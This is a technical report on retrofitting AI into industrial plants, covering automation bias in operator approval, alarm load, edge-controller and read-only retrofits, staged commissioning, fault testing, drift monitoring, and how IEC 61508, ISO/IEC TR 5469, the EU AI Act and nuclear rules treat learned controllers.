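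*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, can make people miss a problem that the software doesn't report. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a flight task in which participants with a computer aid missed about 41% of events when the aid failed to prompt them, while participants without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. This is a particular concern when the operator waits for an alarm, because she may not be looking at the plant at all.

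People may also accept a wrong recommendation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The aid made the repair only after the student confirmed the diagnosis. The students had practised finding faults without the aid for about four hours, passed a test, and been warned to check every diagnosis.

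The aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it make a mistake at the start of the session. Nine of the 44 students who hadn't seen the early mistake (20.4%) approved the wrong final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Because the groups are small, the true rates could be from about 10% to 35% and from 1% to 15%, respectively. Earlier studies using the same kind of simulation found rates between 20% and 75%.

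Five of the 11 students who approved the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it. Four of these five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them said a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. In a plant, the computer's log would show that operators who did the same had made every check.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that repetition makes approval careless. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did no worse than those who had seen five. But a plant operator might see thousands. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. Operators may therefore supervise a more reliable AI less carefully.

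### Whether trained operators would do better

Part of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine tested online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Three other studies that tested specialists this way did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

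People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a plant, rejecting a correct proposal to close a valve can also cause an accident.

An experienced operator would probably do better at her own plant than the students did in the simulator, but neither 20% nor a lower guess should go into a safety calculation until it has been tested at that plant.

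Training and screen design can help, depending on how they are done. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems are expected to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The students in the life-support experiment had heard a warning, but experience of a mistake made much more difference. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a smaller experiment with 24 people, in which practice with missed alarms helped people notice later ones but didn't stop them accepting wrong diagnoses. Operators therefore need to practise with both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

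Showing people the AI's reasons may not be enough to make their approval an effective safeguard. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients needed urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse. Adding notes on the relevant patient data did little to change this.

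The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If an operator can accept a proposal with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, they will probably approve more faulty proposals.

### Alarm load and the time to check

Even a careful operator has time to check only a limited number of proposals. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 144 proposals in a 12-hour shift. At two minutes each, checking them takes almost five hours. With three such systems, checking would take more than 14 hours, which is longer than her shift, so she would have to approve some proposals without checking them.

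Operators who review an AI's proposals must also respond to alarms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that this Romanian refinery cut its alarms from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. Two million alarms in a 30-day month is about 46 a minute across the site. Even if 12 operators shared them equally, each would get one about every 16 seconds, which is too little time to think about an AI's proposal.

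The figures come from Emerson, which supplied the software for the project. Emerson says the refinery now meets an industry guideline of no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. At that rate, one operator position would receive 4,320 alarms a month, so 50,000 a month would meet the guideline only if they were spread over about 12 positions. The article doesn't give the number of positions. A monthly average can also hide a flood of alarms during an upset, when oversight matters most.

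The refinery's engineers achieved the reduction by finding alarms that repeated needlessly or stayed on during normal operation, then testing changes to their limits and priorities. The article doesn't mention any use of machine learning.

A simulator experiment suggests that sorting alarms by priority can help more than adding AI. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had a plain alarm list. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI that detected faults early and recommended steps. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) designed the plant's 80 alarms to include nuisance alarms and alarm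 floods.

During two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. The third fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. During this fault, the AI made no significant difference to the error rate (p = 0.176), while sorting the alarms reduced it (p = 0.034). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool has no effect.

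Neither result is conclusive. The paper compares the first two groups on 31 measures, so one or two p-values could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The analysis included only 21 people from each of the last two groups, so the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from the AI. It also didn't test how people respond when the AI recommends the wrong steps.

### When approval is an independent protection

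Human approval adds little protection if the operator's screen shows the same false tank level that caused the guard's error. However carefully she works, she will probably approve the request that makes the tank overflow.

A second level sensor would expose an error in the first, but if it is connected to the control system, ordinary software can compare the two readings every second without an operator. An operator adds the most protection when she has evidence that isn't in the plant's data, such as a phone call from a maintenance crew or a strange noise from a pump.

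Human approval can be an independent protection for infrequent decisions with large consequences, such as starting another chiller or widening the AI's limits. The operator needs time to find out what the AI doesn't know, the plant has to stay safe while she does, and she has to be free to refuse without trouble from her managers. Approving a small valve movement every few minutes meets almost none of these conditions, so a guard and a separate trip are better protection for those movements.

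An owner can test how well approval works by mixing wrong proposals into ordinary ones on a training simulator. If operators reject 29 wrong proposals in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors, as a tenfold reduction in risk requires. The test should include false sensor readings and a realistic number of alarms. Operators may still miss more errors than the test suggests on a quiet night shift, when nobody expects a wrong proposal.

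## What old equipment permits and how AI is introduced to it

To find out how many wrong proposals operators catch, an owner needs a training simulator that behaves like the plant. Many older plants don't have one, and missing records make one hard to build. But some old equipment limits how much damage any AI can do.

### How age helps and hinders

An old tank may have a float switch that cuts power to the pump through a relay. The relay runs no program and has no network connection, so a learned controller can't override it, and neither can an intruder who takes over that controller.

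Closed controllers offer weaker protection, because they only slow attackers down. Researchers at the security firm Forescout tested this by using AI to transfer an attack from one PLC to another. According to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, they succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help and more than $500 of AI usage in the final stage. A further attempt left the PLC unusable. These difficulties would put off many criminals, but not a government.

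The same closed equipment makes a safe connection harder to build. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an AI assistant that writes PLC programs for a small sorting machine. The developers gave it a list of the machine's labeled inputs and outputs, but still had to explain how the parts fit together and what the signals meant. At a 30-year-old plant, the person who could explain this may have retired.

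Sensors are another weak point. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that runs a heating network at a research factory. Each heat store has three temperature sensors, too few to show exactly how much heat it holds, and most industrial sites have fewer instruments than this factory. Old interlocks can also leave gaps in the AI's data. If a float switch stops a pump but sends no signal to the PLC, the AI detects an open valve with no flow and may keep opening it.

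Owners told CISA that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). A cheaper option is to keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic before it reaches the PLC, but this leaves the connection between the gateway and the PLC unprotected.

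A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that 26% of working AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Poor records may help explain this uncertainty. A deployment typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment vendor, and none of them documents whether the whole chain can send a command. An owner who wants advisory AI should therefore start by checking that the AI already on site can't write to control systems.

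### Three retrofits compared

An owner can copy data out of the old system, add a small computer (an *edge controller*) that writes a few approved values to it, or replace the controller. The table gives typical answers, which vary from site to site.

| | Read-only tap | Edge controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI runs | Outside the control network | On an industrial computer at the site | In the new controller or beside it |
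| Delay | Seconds to minutes, plus the operator's time | Three to five minutes per decision in the cases below | Milliseconds to seconds |
| If the AI fails | Operators lose its advice | The old controller holds the last value or returns to its own rules | The new controller needs a fallback program, which engineers have to write |
| Outage | Usually none if the plant has a historian | Short, to load logic that accepts outside values | Long, or many short ones |
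| What to retest | Data accuracy and network load | Limits, timeouts, handover and every loop in the edited program | Every signal, loop, alarm and interlock |

For the tap, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, 2026) and seven partner agencies recommend a replicated historian, an approach similar to NAMUR's architecture. They also say that analytics systems shouldn't be able to command equipment. If an owner later wants to bring the AI's targets back inside, the agencies advise against adding a second data diode that points inward, because software on the trusted side would then have to process whatever arrives.

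The heating network that Lademann and colleagues examine has the second kind of connection. It has a boiler, a heat store and two engines that produce heat and electricity. Every 180 seconds, the AI chooses one of three settings for each of these four units (81 possible combinations) and overwrites the PLC's supervisory rules through an interface on the PLC. The PLC still sequences the pumps and valves and controls temperatures. If the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, which is 45 to 85°C during production, the old rules take over until it returns.

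*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an edge controller for the cooling systems of existing hotels. One computer per building runs the learned components, and only a separate program communicates with the building's controls. The AI would control the valves directly by choosing their positions, but fixed code lets each valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. A closed valve therefore takes at least 50 minutes to open fully, which is acceptable for hotel cooling but too slow for a vessel of flammable gas. So far the AI has run on 104 units without acting on them.

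Replacing the controller takes the most work. Control Global's *Hunting the elusive snipe* describes a site where staff would rather solder circuit boards in a garage than give up a control system that paid for itself decades ago. One reason is that efficiency and profit could suffer while engineers moved many control loops to a new system.

Published cost figures are rough. ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, cites an estimate of $65 billion for obsolete automation systems worldwide. If a third of that is DCS equipment, that third covers more than 10 million inputs and outputs. This works out to at most about $2,200 per input or output, or $6.5 million for a plant with 3,000 of them. The estimate may leave out engineering, testing and lost production.

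Owners can also replace only part of the equipment. Automation World's *Bridging The Gap From Legacy Hardware To Industrial AI*, an industry viewpoint, suggests fitting old motors with modern variable-speed drives, which report each motor's load and behaviour. An AI then gets better data, and the owner doesn't have to rebuild the production line.

The edge controller is the best choice when the old controller is still reliable and conditions change too often for operators to keep up. If operators need a new target only once or twice a shift, the tap provides most of the benefit with much less to test. Adding AI is rarely enough reason to install a new controller, because an edge controller can usually supply the same targets.

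### Six stages of commissioning

CISA and its partners advise owners to test AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then in the plant. The next table applies this advice in six stages to the 3-metre tank from the start of the report, where the AI may eventually set targets between 2.5 and 3.2 metres. The numbers are illustrative, and each owner has to choose limits that suit the process.

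| Stage | Pass condition on the tank |
|---|---|
| 1. Check instruments and interlocks | The sensor agrees with a hand measurement to within 2 cm at three levels, and the float switch stops the real pump |
| 2. Train or test on a simulator | The simulator reproduces two recorded weeks to within 5 cm, and the AI keeps the level between 2.0 and 3.5 metres in every simulated fault |
| 3. Run beside the plant without acting | Over 14 days, every target is within limits, and forecasts are within 5 cm for seven days in a row |
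| 4. Let operators enter the AI's targets | Over four weeks, operators record a reason for every rejection, engineers resolve each one, and the tank runs at least as well as before |
| 5. Let the AI write one target in a narrow range | Over 14 days between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, the AI causes no alarms and passes the fault tests described below |
| 6. Widen the range | The AI meets the same conditions again after each step |

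The first stage can improve a plant before any AI is installed. A sticking valve or a drifting sensor also harms a PID loop, so repairing it may bring part of the saving the owner hoped to get from AI.

Passing the second stage proves less than it seems to, as the heating network shows. Lademann and colleagues compared the AI with the existing rules over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real equipment:

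| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | 8.8 cents | 7.2 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Deviation below target temperature | 1.1°C | 0.9°C | 1.1°C | 3.5°C |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation the AI cut costs by 18%, but on the real equipment it raised them by almost 4% and supplied heat well below the target temperature. The real trials were short and began from different temperatures, so the cost difference could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the temperature shortfall. The developers had calibrated their simulator with measurements from the site, and its energy totals were within 6% of the real ones over two days. However, several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, a sign that something in the simulator or the measurements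 was wrong.

A simulator built from a plant's old records can also get cause and effect backwards. The existing controls in a hotel open the cooling valve when a room is hot, so the records show open valves and hot rooms together. For some units, the first simulator that Ali and colleagues built reproduced this link instead of the valve's cooling effect. An AI trained on that simulator could learn to close the valve in a hot room. Tests like those for BCOOLER would expose this fault, because opening the simulated valve wouldn't cool the room.

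The third stage, often called *shadow mode*, uses real data but can't show whether the AI's choices are good. If the AI would open a valve to 40% but the existing loop opens it to 50%, nobody sees the effect of 40%. Ali and colleagues therefore count how often the AI's large departures from the existing control go in the physically right direction, such as more cooling for a warm room. They conclude that only a trial with the AI in control can show whether it performs better.

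The conditions for leaving shadow mode vary widely. In the hotel system, a unit can qualify after five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and it loses that status if the measured rate reaches 60%. Even after a unit qualifies, the controls ignore its output until its registration is changed to live. A 40% limit may suit a hotel's comfort settings, but it would be far too high for a chemical reactor.

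*BALLAST* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for a security system that keeps altering parts of a plant's controls to confuse attackers. The system watches for 14 days and has to keep its prediction error below 0.1 for seven days in a row. For the next 14 days it acts half as often as normal, with double the safety margin, and it passes only if 5,000 changes cause no violations.

Even 5,000 changes without a violation is weak evidence about rare faults. Under the statistical rule used earlier for trips, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 in 5,000 changes cause a violation. At one change every four minutes, that still allows up to about 79 violations a year. The evidence is weaker still because the rule assumes the changes are independent, and conditions four minutes apart are usually similar. A two-week trial can expose a bad controller, but the plant still needs its independent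 trips.

The fourth stage tests whether the AI's values work on the real process while a person can still refuse them. ENEOS spent six months on this stage at Yokkaichi. In the last two stages, the owner should widen the range only after the AI has met the conditions across different seasons and production rates, because good performance in two quiet weeks of spring is little evidence that the AI can handle a November storm.

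### Testing faults on purpose

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the method, recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. On the tank, they should create faults deliberately, first on a test system and then in the plant during a quiet period, with someone beside the pump's stop button:

- *A dead sensor.* They disconnect the level sensor. The DCS has to refuse new targets at once and sound an alarm.
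- *A believable wrong reading.* They make the signal read 0.3 metres low. The AI and its guard will probably miss this, so the test passes if the float switch still stops the pump at the right level.
- *A lost connection.* They unplug the network cable, then separately freeze the AI program while its communication program keeps running. In both cases, the DCS has to hold the target and sound an alarm within 30 seconds.
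- *A power cut.* They switch the edge controller off and on again. It has to come back in advisory mode and wait for an operator to enable it.
- *Return to manual.* An operator takes over without warning and runs the tank for a full shift. The valve should move by less than one point at the handover.

The power cut can reveal a slow restart. The first version of the hotel system took 112 seconds to rebuild its data every time it started. The current version starts within seconds and saves its state every cycle, so it can resume where it stopped.

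The heating network's AI resumes without operator action as soon as the old rules have brought the temperature back into range. If the AI caused the problem, it may cause it again an hour later, and the plant could switch between the AI and the old rules all night. An owner can prevent this by disabling the AI after, say, its third fallback in a day.

### Upkeep after commissioning

An AI that passes every stage still has to keep up with the plant. To detect drift, engineers can compare each day's forecasts with what happened and keep a running total:

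S = max(0, previous S + today's average error − k)

The allowance k is slightly above the normal error. If forecasts of the tank's level are usually off by 2 cm, k could be 3 cm, with an alarm when S exceeds 10. One day with an error of 9 cm raises S from 0 to 6, and it then falls by 1 a day. If a worn valve raises the error to 5 cm every day, S grows by 2 a day and the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

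The alarm doesn't show the cause, so engineers should check the sensor before they retrain the model. Otherwise, the model may learn to treat a false reading as normal.

A *frozen* model changes only when someone installs a new version, so earlier tests still apply to it. A *continually learning* model adapts by itself, but the version in service may never have been tested. The hotel system uses both approaches. Its forecaster makes one small adjustment every five minutes. In tests on 18 months of hotel data, it settled within a week and predicted temperatures to within 0.4°C on average without separate retraining. Several checks reject missing or impossible readings and cap how far any single reading can shift the model, but they don't stop slow errors. A sensor that drifts by 0.05°C a week can give plausible readings all year and still end up off by 2.6°C.

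The component that chooses valve positions doesn't change during the day. At 2 a.m., the system trains a new version, penalizing it for straying far from the current version's choices. It scores the new version on data from Sundays left out of training, then installs it between two control decisions. Engineers can undo the change by copying back the old file. This is a sensible compromise for a hotel. In a hazardous plant, a person should approve each new version, and weekly or monthly updates would leave time to repeat the simulator tests.

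Plants already have a procedure for such decisions, called *management of change*, in which engineers review an alteration before anyone makes it. It should cover the AI and everything the AI depends on:

- After replacing a sensor with one of the same type, engineers repeat the first stage for that sensor.
- A larger pump sends the AI back to the simulator. Lademann and colleagues warn that such changes may require an updated simulator, retraining and a new search for good training settings.
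- A new model version has to pass the simulator tests and a period in shadow mode, even if the equipment is the same.
- If someone changes an alarm or trip setting, engineers check that the AI's limits still leave enough room below it.

An old version of a model is safe to restore only if it still matches the plant. If the owner installs a larger pump and the new model fails, the previous model won't help, because it was trained on the smaller pump. The plant should then return to conventional control. Engineers also need to store each model with its limits, its sensor list and the factors that convert readings into the right units. A model built for readings in metres could do a lot of damage if it received them in centimetres.

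The UK NCSC asks owners for a tested procedure for running the plant by hand, and regular manual shifts keep operators able to use it. A plant with two shifts a day has about 60 a month. If four crews each run one shift a month without the AI, the owner loses about a fifteenth of the AI's savings. The owner can also compare these shifts with the rest to check regularly whether the AI still saves anything.

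### The risk of keeping an old controller

Supporters of replacement object that a tap or an edge controller leaves an ageing machine in control, which gets riskier every year. The UK NCSC gives good reasons for this concern, as obsolete products no longer receive security updates, lack newer defences and require skills that are increasingly hard to find. The agency accepts network segmentation as a temporary measure, but wants owners to set a timeline for replacement.

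It also says that owners should treat obsolete products as untrusted and not use them for security controls. This weakens the edge retrofit, because the owner can't count on an old PLC's limits on the AI's targets to stop an intruder, though they can still catch the AI's mistakes. A newer gateway in front of the PLC has to block intruders.

The evidence that the danger is growing is weaker. ABI Research's *CISA Raising Alarm Bells* notes that several of the operator screens that attackers compromised were unsupported legacy devices. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a security vendor's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, but doesn't say how many involved obsolete equipment. The $65 billion estimate can't show a trend either. *Biting the bullet* (Hearn, 2014) attributed it to ARC Advisory Group, which still uses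 the same figure for systems near the end of their lives.

An owner can use the plant's stock of spare parts to estimate when a replacement must start. If a site has eight spare control cards and used three in the past year, the spares will last about two years and eight months at that rate. A replacement that takes two years to plan and install would have to start within eight months.

The objection is a strong argument for replacing an old controller on time, but not for tighter AI control. A plant can install a new controller and keep its AI in an advisory role. It can also build the AI's connection on a current standard such as OPC UA, which many makes of equipment support, so that the connection still works after the replacement. The owner should run the new controller with conventional loops for a few months before enabling the AI. If both start on the same day and the level begins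 to swing, engineers will have trouble telling which one is the cause.

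## What safety standards and law allow

Even if an AI passes every commissioning test, an inspector, insurer or certifier may still want other evidence. Under most safety standards and laws, the rules depend mainly on whether the AI is part of a safety function or can affect one. There are no separate rules for AI that advises, sets targets or moves valves. As a result, a plant may let a neural network run a column of flammable hydrocarbons, yet have no accepted way to let a much smaller network control when one emergency valve closes.

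### Learned components under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The software rules in IEC 61508 cover systems that carry out safety functions. An AI that sets the tank's target level or moves its inlet valve is part of ordinary control, so these rules don't apply to it unless the owner also relies on it for protection. The owner must still show that the safety functions can handle the demands the AI may cause, and that a fault in the AI can't disable them.

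Independent reviewers check this separation before start-up. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, gives part of a typical checklist, which includes whether the designers kept safety functions separate from other functions in both hardware and software. Some equipment has stricter rules. A standard for protective systems on industrial furnaces, quoted by nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site on product rules, requires sensors that are independent of the process control system. The two systems may exchange operating data if this doesn't compromise safety. A learned controller could therefore use temperature readings from the protective system, which would still need its own thermometer.

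Putting a learned component inside the trip is much harder. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, presents the standard as less strict, citing guidance that is neutral on AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels.

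The table entry behind this guidance is narrower than either account suggests. TR 5469, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2024), a partnership between the International Organization for Standardization and IEC, gives the entry's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Taken literally, the entry covers AI that corrects faults in a safety system, not AI that decides whether the pressure is too high. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice, so the entry isn't an absolute ban.

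Railway engineers have a similar table. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to remind readers that the table is mainly for the software architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The working group also wants to add examples of AI used in areas that aren't critical to safety.

The narrow reading doesn't much help a developer who wants to use machine learning in a trip, because the rest of IEC 61508 is hard to satisfy. Lundteigen lists four properties that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An engineer can specify the gas vessel's trip in one sentence, for example "close the inlet valve at 13 bar". If a neural network learns to recognise dangerous pressure patterns instead, its specification is implicit in the training data, and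 nobody can review the network line by line.

ISO/IEC reviewed the standard's tables of software techniques to see which suit AI. Many do, including performance testing and configuration management. But formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application, and coding rules that work for the underlying software libraries are very difficult to apply to the learned model.

A third edition is close to publication. The final text of the software part was formally registered on 1 June 2026, according to an IEC status notice, and IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the end of voting. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group, predicts publication in early 2027. IEC's list of significant changes doesn't mention AI. It includes guidance on "data driven systems", but engineers also use that term for conventional software configured by entering data. ISO/IEC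 reported in 2024 that the AI entry was under review, so developers won't know whether it remains until the new edition is published. The new edition also adds requirements for offline software tools, which could affect owners who want to use a language model to write safety programs.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside safety functions. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. It classifies each use of AI by *usage level*, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The plant examples in the table are illustrative.

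| Usage level | Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A learned trip that closes the gas vessel's inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses wear in the trip's valve |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model that writes the trip's program |
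| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't | A language model that writes a diagnostic program for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A direct controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | A model that forecasts bearing wear in an office fan from data sent through a diode |

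ISO/IEC then sorts the technology itself into three classes. Class I AI, such as a simple linear formula whose constants an engineer sets by hand, can meet existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards cover part of the problem and additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them may be Class I.

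At level D, an owner can use any class of AI and rely on existing safety methods. At every other level, Class II needs extra evidence, and there is no known way to justify using Class III. Those levels also require training to take place during development, so only level D allows a model that keeps learning in service.

The three cases that matter most to an owner come out as follows:

- *An advisory model* may be at level D or C. A one-way link doesn't settle the matter, because advice can still change what happens in the plant. If operators follow a model's advice to run the gas vessel at 12 bar instead of 10, the trip may have to act more often. ISO/IEC gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C.
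- *A direct controller* is normally at level C for the same reason, even if it shares no hardware with the trip. A frozen Class II controller needs additional verification, and a Class III controller has no accepted set of methods.
- *A learned trip* is at level A1. A Class II trip is possible in principle if the developer can identify and meet the extra requirements.

The result for direct controllers is stricter than IEC 61511, which lets an owner use an unproven controller if the trip is good enough for constant demands. An owner could reasonably argue that such a trip keeps the AI's behaviour sufficiently controlled, but ISO/IEC doesn't say that this would qualify for level D. The argument also fails for hazards that no trip detects, such as corrosion.

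The rule on learning would keep the hotel cooling system's self-adjusting forecaster out of level C. The system retrains the valve controller overnight, and a developer could argue that this counts as offline training if someone tests each version before it is used.

### A critique of TR 5469, and its successor

Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 is purely informative, so it sets no requirements for developers. Courts may still treat it as evidence of good practice.

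Ladkin also objects that the report's description of AI doesn't fit adaptive controllers. In the wording he quotes, an AI system combines a model, which holds the knowledge, with an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. In an adaptive controller, the learned part is the controller itself, which sends commands to actuators. His example is an experimental NASA aircraft whose neural network helped the pilot fly with damaged control surfaces and kept learning in flight.

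The published report instead describes AI as a model together with the parameters it gets from training. Ladkin's objection to the split between model and algorithm therefore applies to wording that ISO/IEC has since replaced. But he is still right that standards don't adequately cover adaptive controllers, since TR 5469 has no route at level C for a controller that learns in service.

ISO/IEC is developing a three-part specification, TS 22440, to follow the report, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI in safety functions, conventional protection for systems that use AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The series will also consider how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC lists the requirements part as registered as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on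 a draft of the examples as closed in April 2026. Formal requirements would give a certifier something to check a learned component against, which TR 5469 doesn't provide.

### An optimiser under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a *safety component* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on this list. An AI system that monitors pressure at a small waterworks can therefore be high-risk under this part of the Act, even though one that moves valves at a chemical plant isn't.

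The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A protective shutdown triggered by a learned model at a waterworks meets the first condition. An AI controller that directly sets the chlorine dose may meet the second, because a wrong dose can make people ill.

It is less clear whether an optimiser that can cause a trip but does nothing to prevent harm counts as a safety component. Suppose one sets the target level at a waterworks, and a bad target makes the level switch stop the pump. The optimiser has no safety function, so only the second test could cover it. If a full storage tank supplies customers until the pump restarts, the failure endangers nobody, and the optimiser is probably not a safety component. If the stoppage cuts off a hospital or lets dirty groundwater into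 the pipes, it may well be one.

The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An optimiser doesn't directly protect anything, so its supplier could argue that it falls outside the definition. But a preamble can't override a definition, though it can help interpret it, so a supplier whose optimiser could cause a dangerous loss of water shouldn't rely on the preamble alone. The supplier also has to check the definition against the EU's 2026 changes to the Act.

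Those changes, known as the Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for water, gas, heating and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment. Both dates could therefore apply to a pressure vessel in a gas supply network.

The high-risk rules don't prohibit any particular degree of coupling, but they require the supplier to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and robustness, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The supplier can assess its own compliance for the infrastructure uses listed above. An owner who builds an AI in-house and puts it into service takes on the supplier's duties.

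### Self-evolving safety functions in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. When such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system, not the whole machine. A compressor would need this assessment if it had a self-learning emergency stop, but not merely because it had a self-learning energy optimiser alongside a conventional emergency stop.

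The phrase "self-evolving" clearly fits a model that keeps learning after installation. Whether it covers a frozen neural network is open to argument, because the network learned its behaviour in training but doesn't change in use. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the assessment has reason to choose the narrower reading.

Some of the regulation's requirements still apply to ordinary control. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Evidence that a learned controller complies would include fixed limits and a working manual mode.

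The regulation can also make the owner of an old machine take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This can happen if the owner changes the machine in a way its maker didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Adding an AI that only reads data is unlikely to trigger these duties, but letting it run a compressor beyond its original speed range might.

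### Nuclear plants

US rules for power reactors have long required the separation that IEC 61511 encourages elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) General Design Criterion 24 requires owners to limit connections between control and protection systems so that the connections don't significantly impair safety. If a control component fails, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

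An owner who wants to add AI to an existing reactor may need approval even if the AI is kept separate from the protection system. Another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, requires advance approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed for the plant. An AI that ran the feedwater pumps could exceed this limit by interrupting the water supply more often, which would raise the demand rate on the protection system, even if that system shut the reactor down safely every time.

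British regulation relies less on detailed rules about technology. A nuclear operator has to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and defend the result in a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. In principle this allows a learned component however tightly it is coupled to the controls, but the operator needs evidence that will convince the regulator.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no new requirements. The regulators say an AI system needs more scrutiny the more independently it acts and the more serious its failure would be, and they expect developers to build on established nuclear safety engineering. A model that only advises on maintenance would therefore need much less evidence than one that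 moves a reactor's valves. The American rules may change, because in May 2025 the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations extensively.

### Whether the gaps protect plants or hold them back

There is no accepted route for machine-learned trips, and this is easy to defend. A trip may have to act only once in ten years, so a plant's own records contain few or no examples of the conditions it must recognise. ISO/IEC warns that a model can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. An owner gives up very little by keeping a pressure switch that already works.

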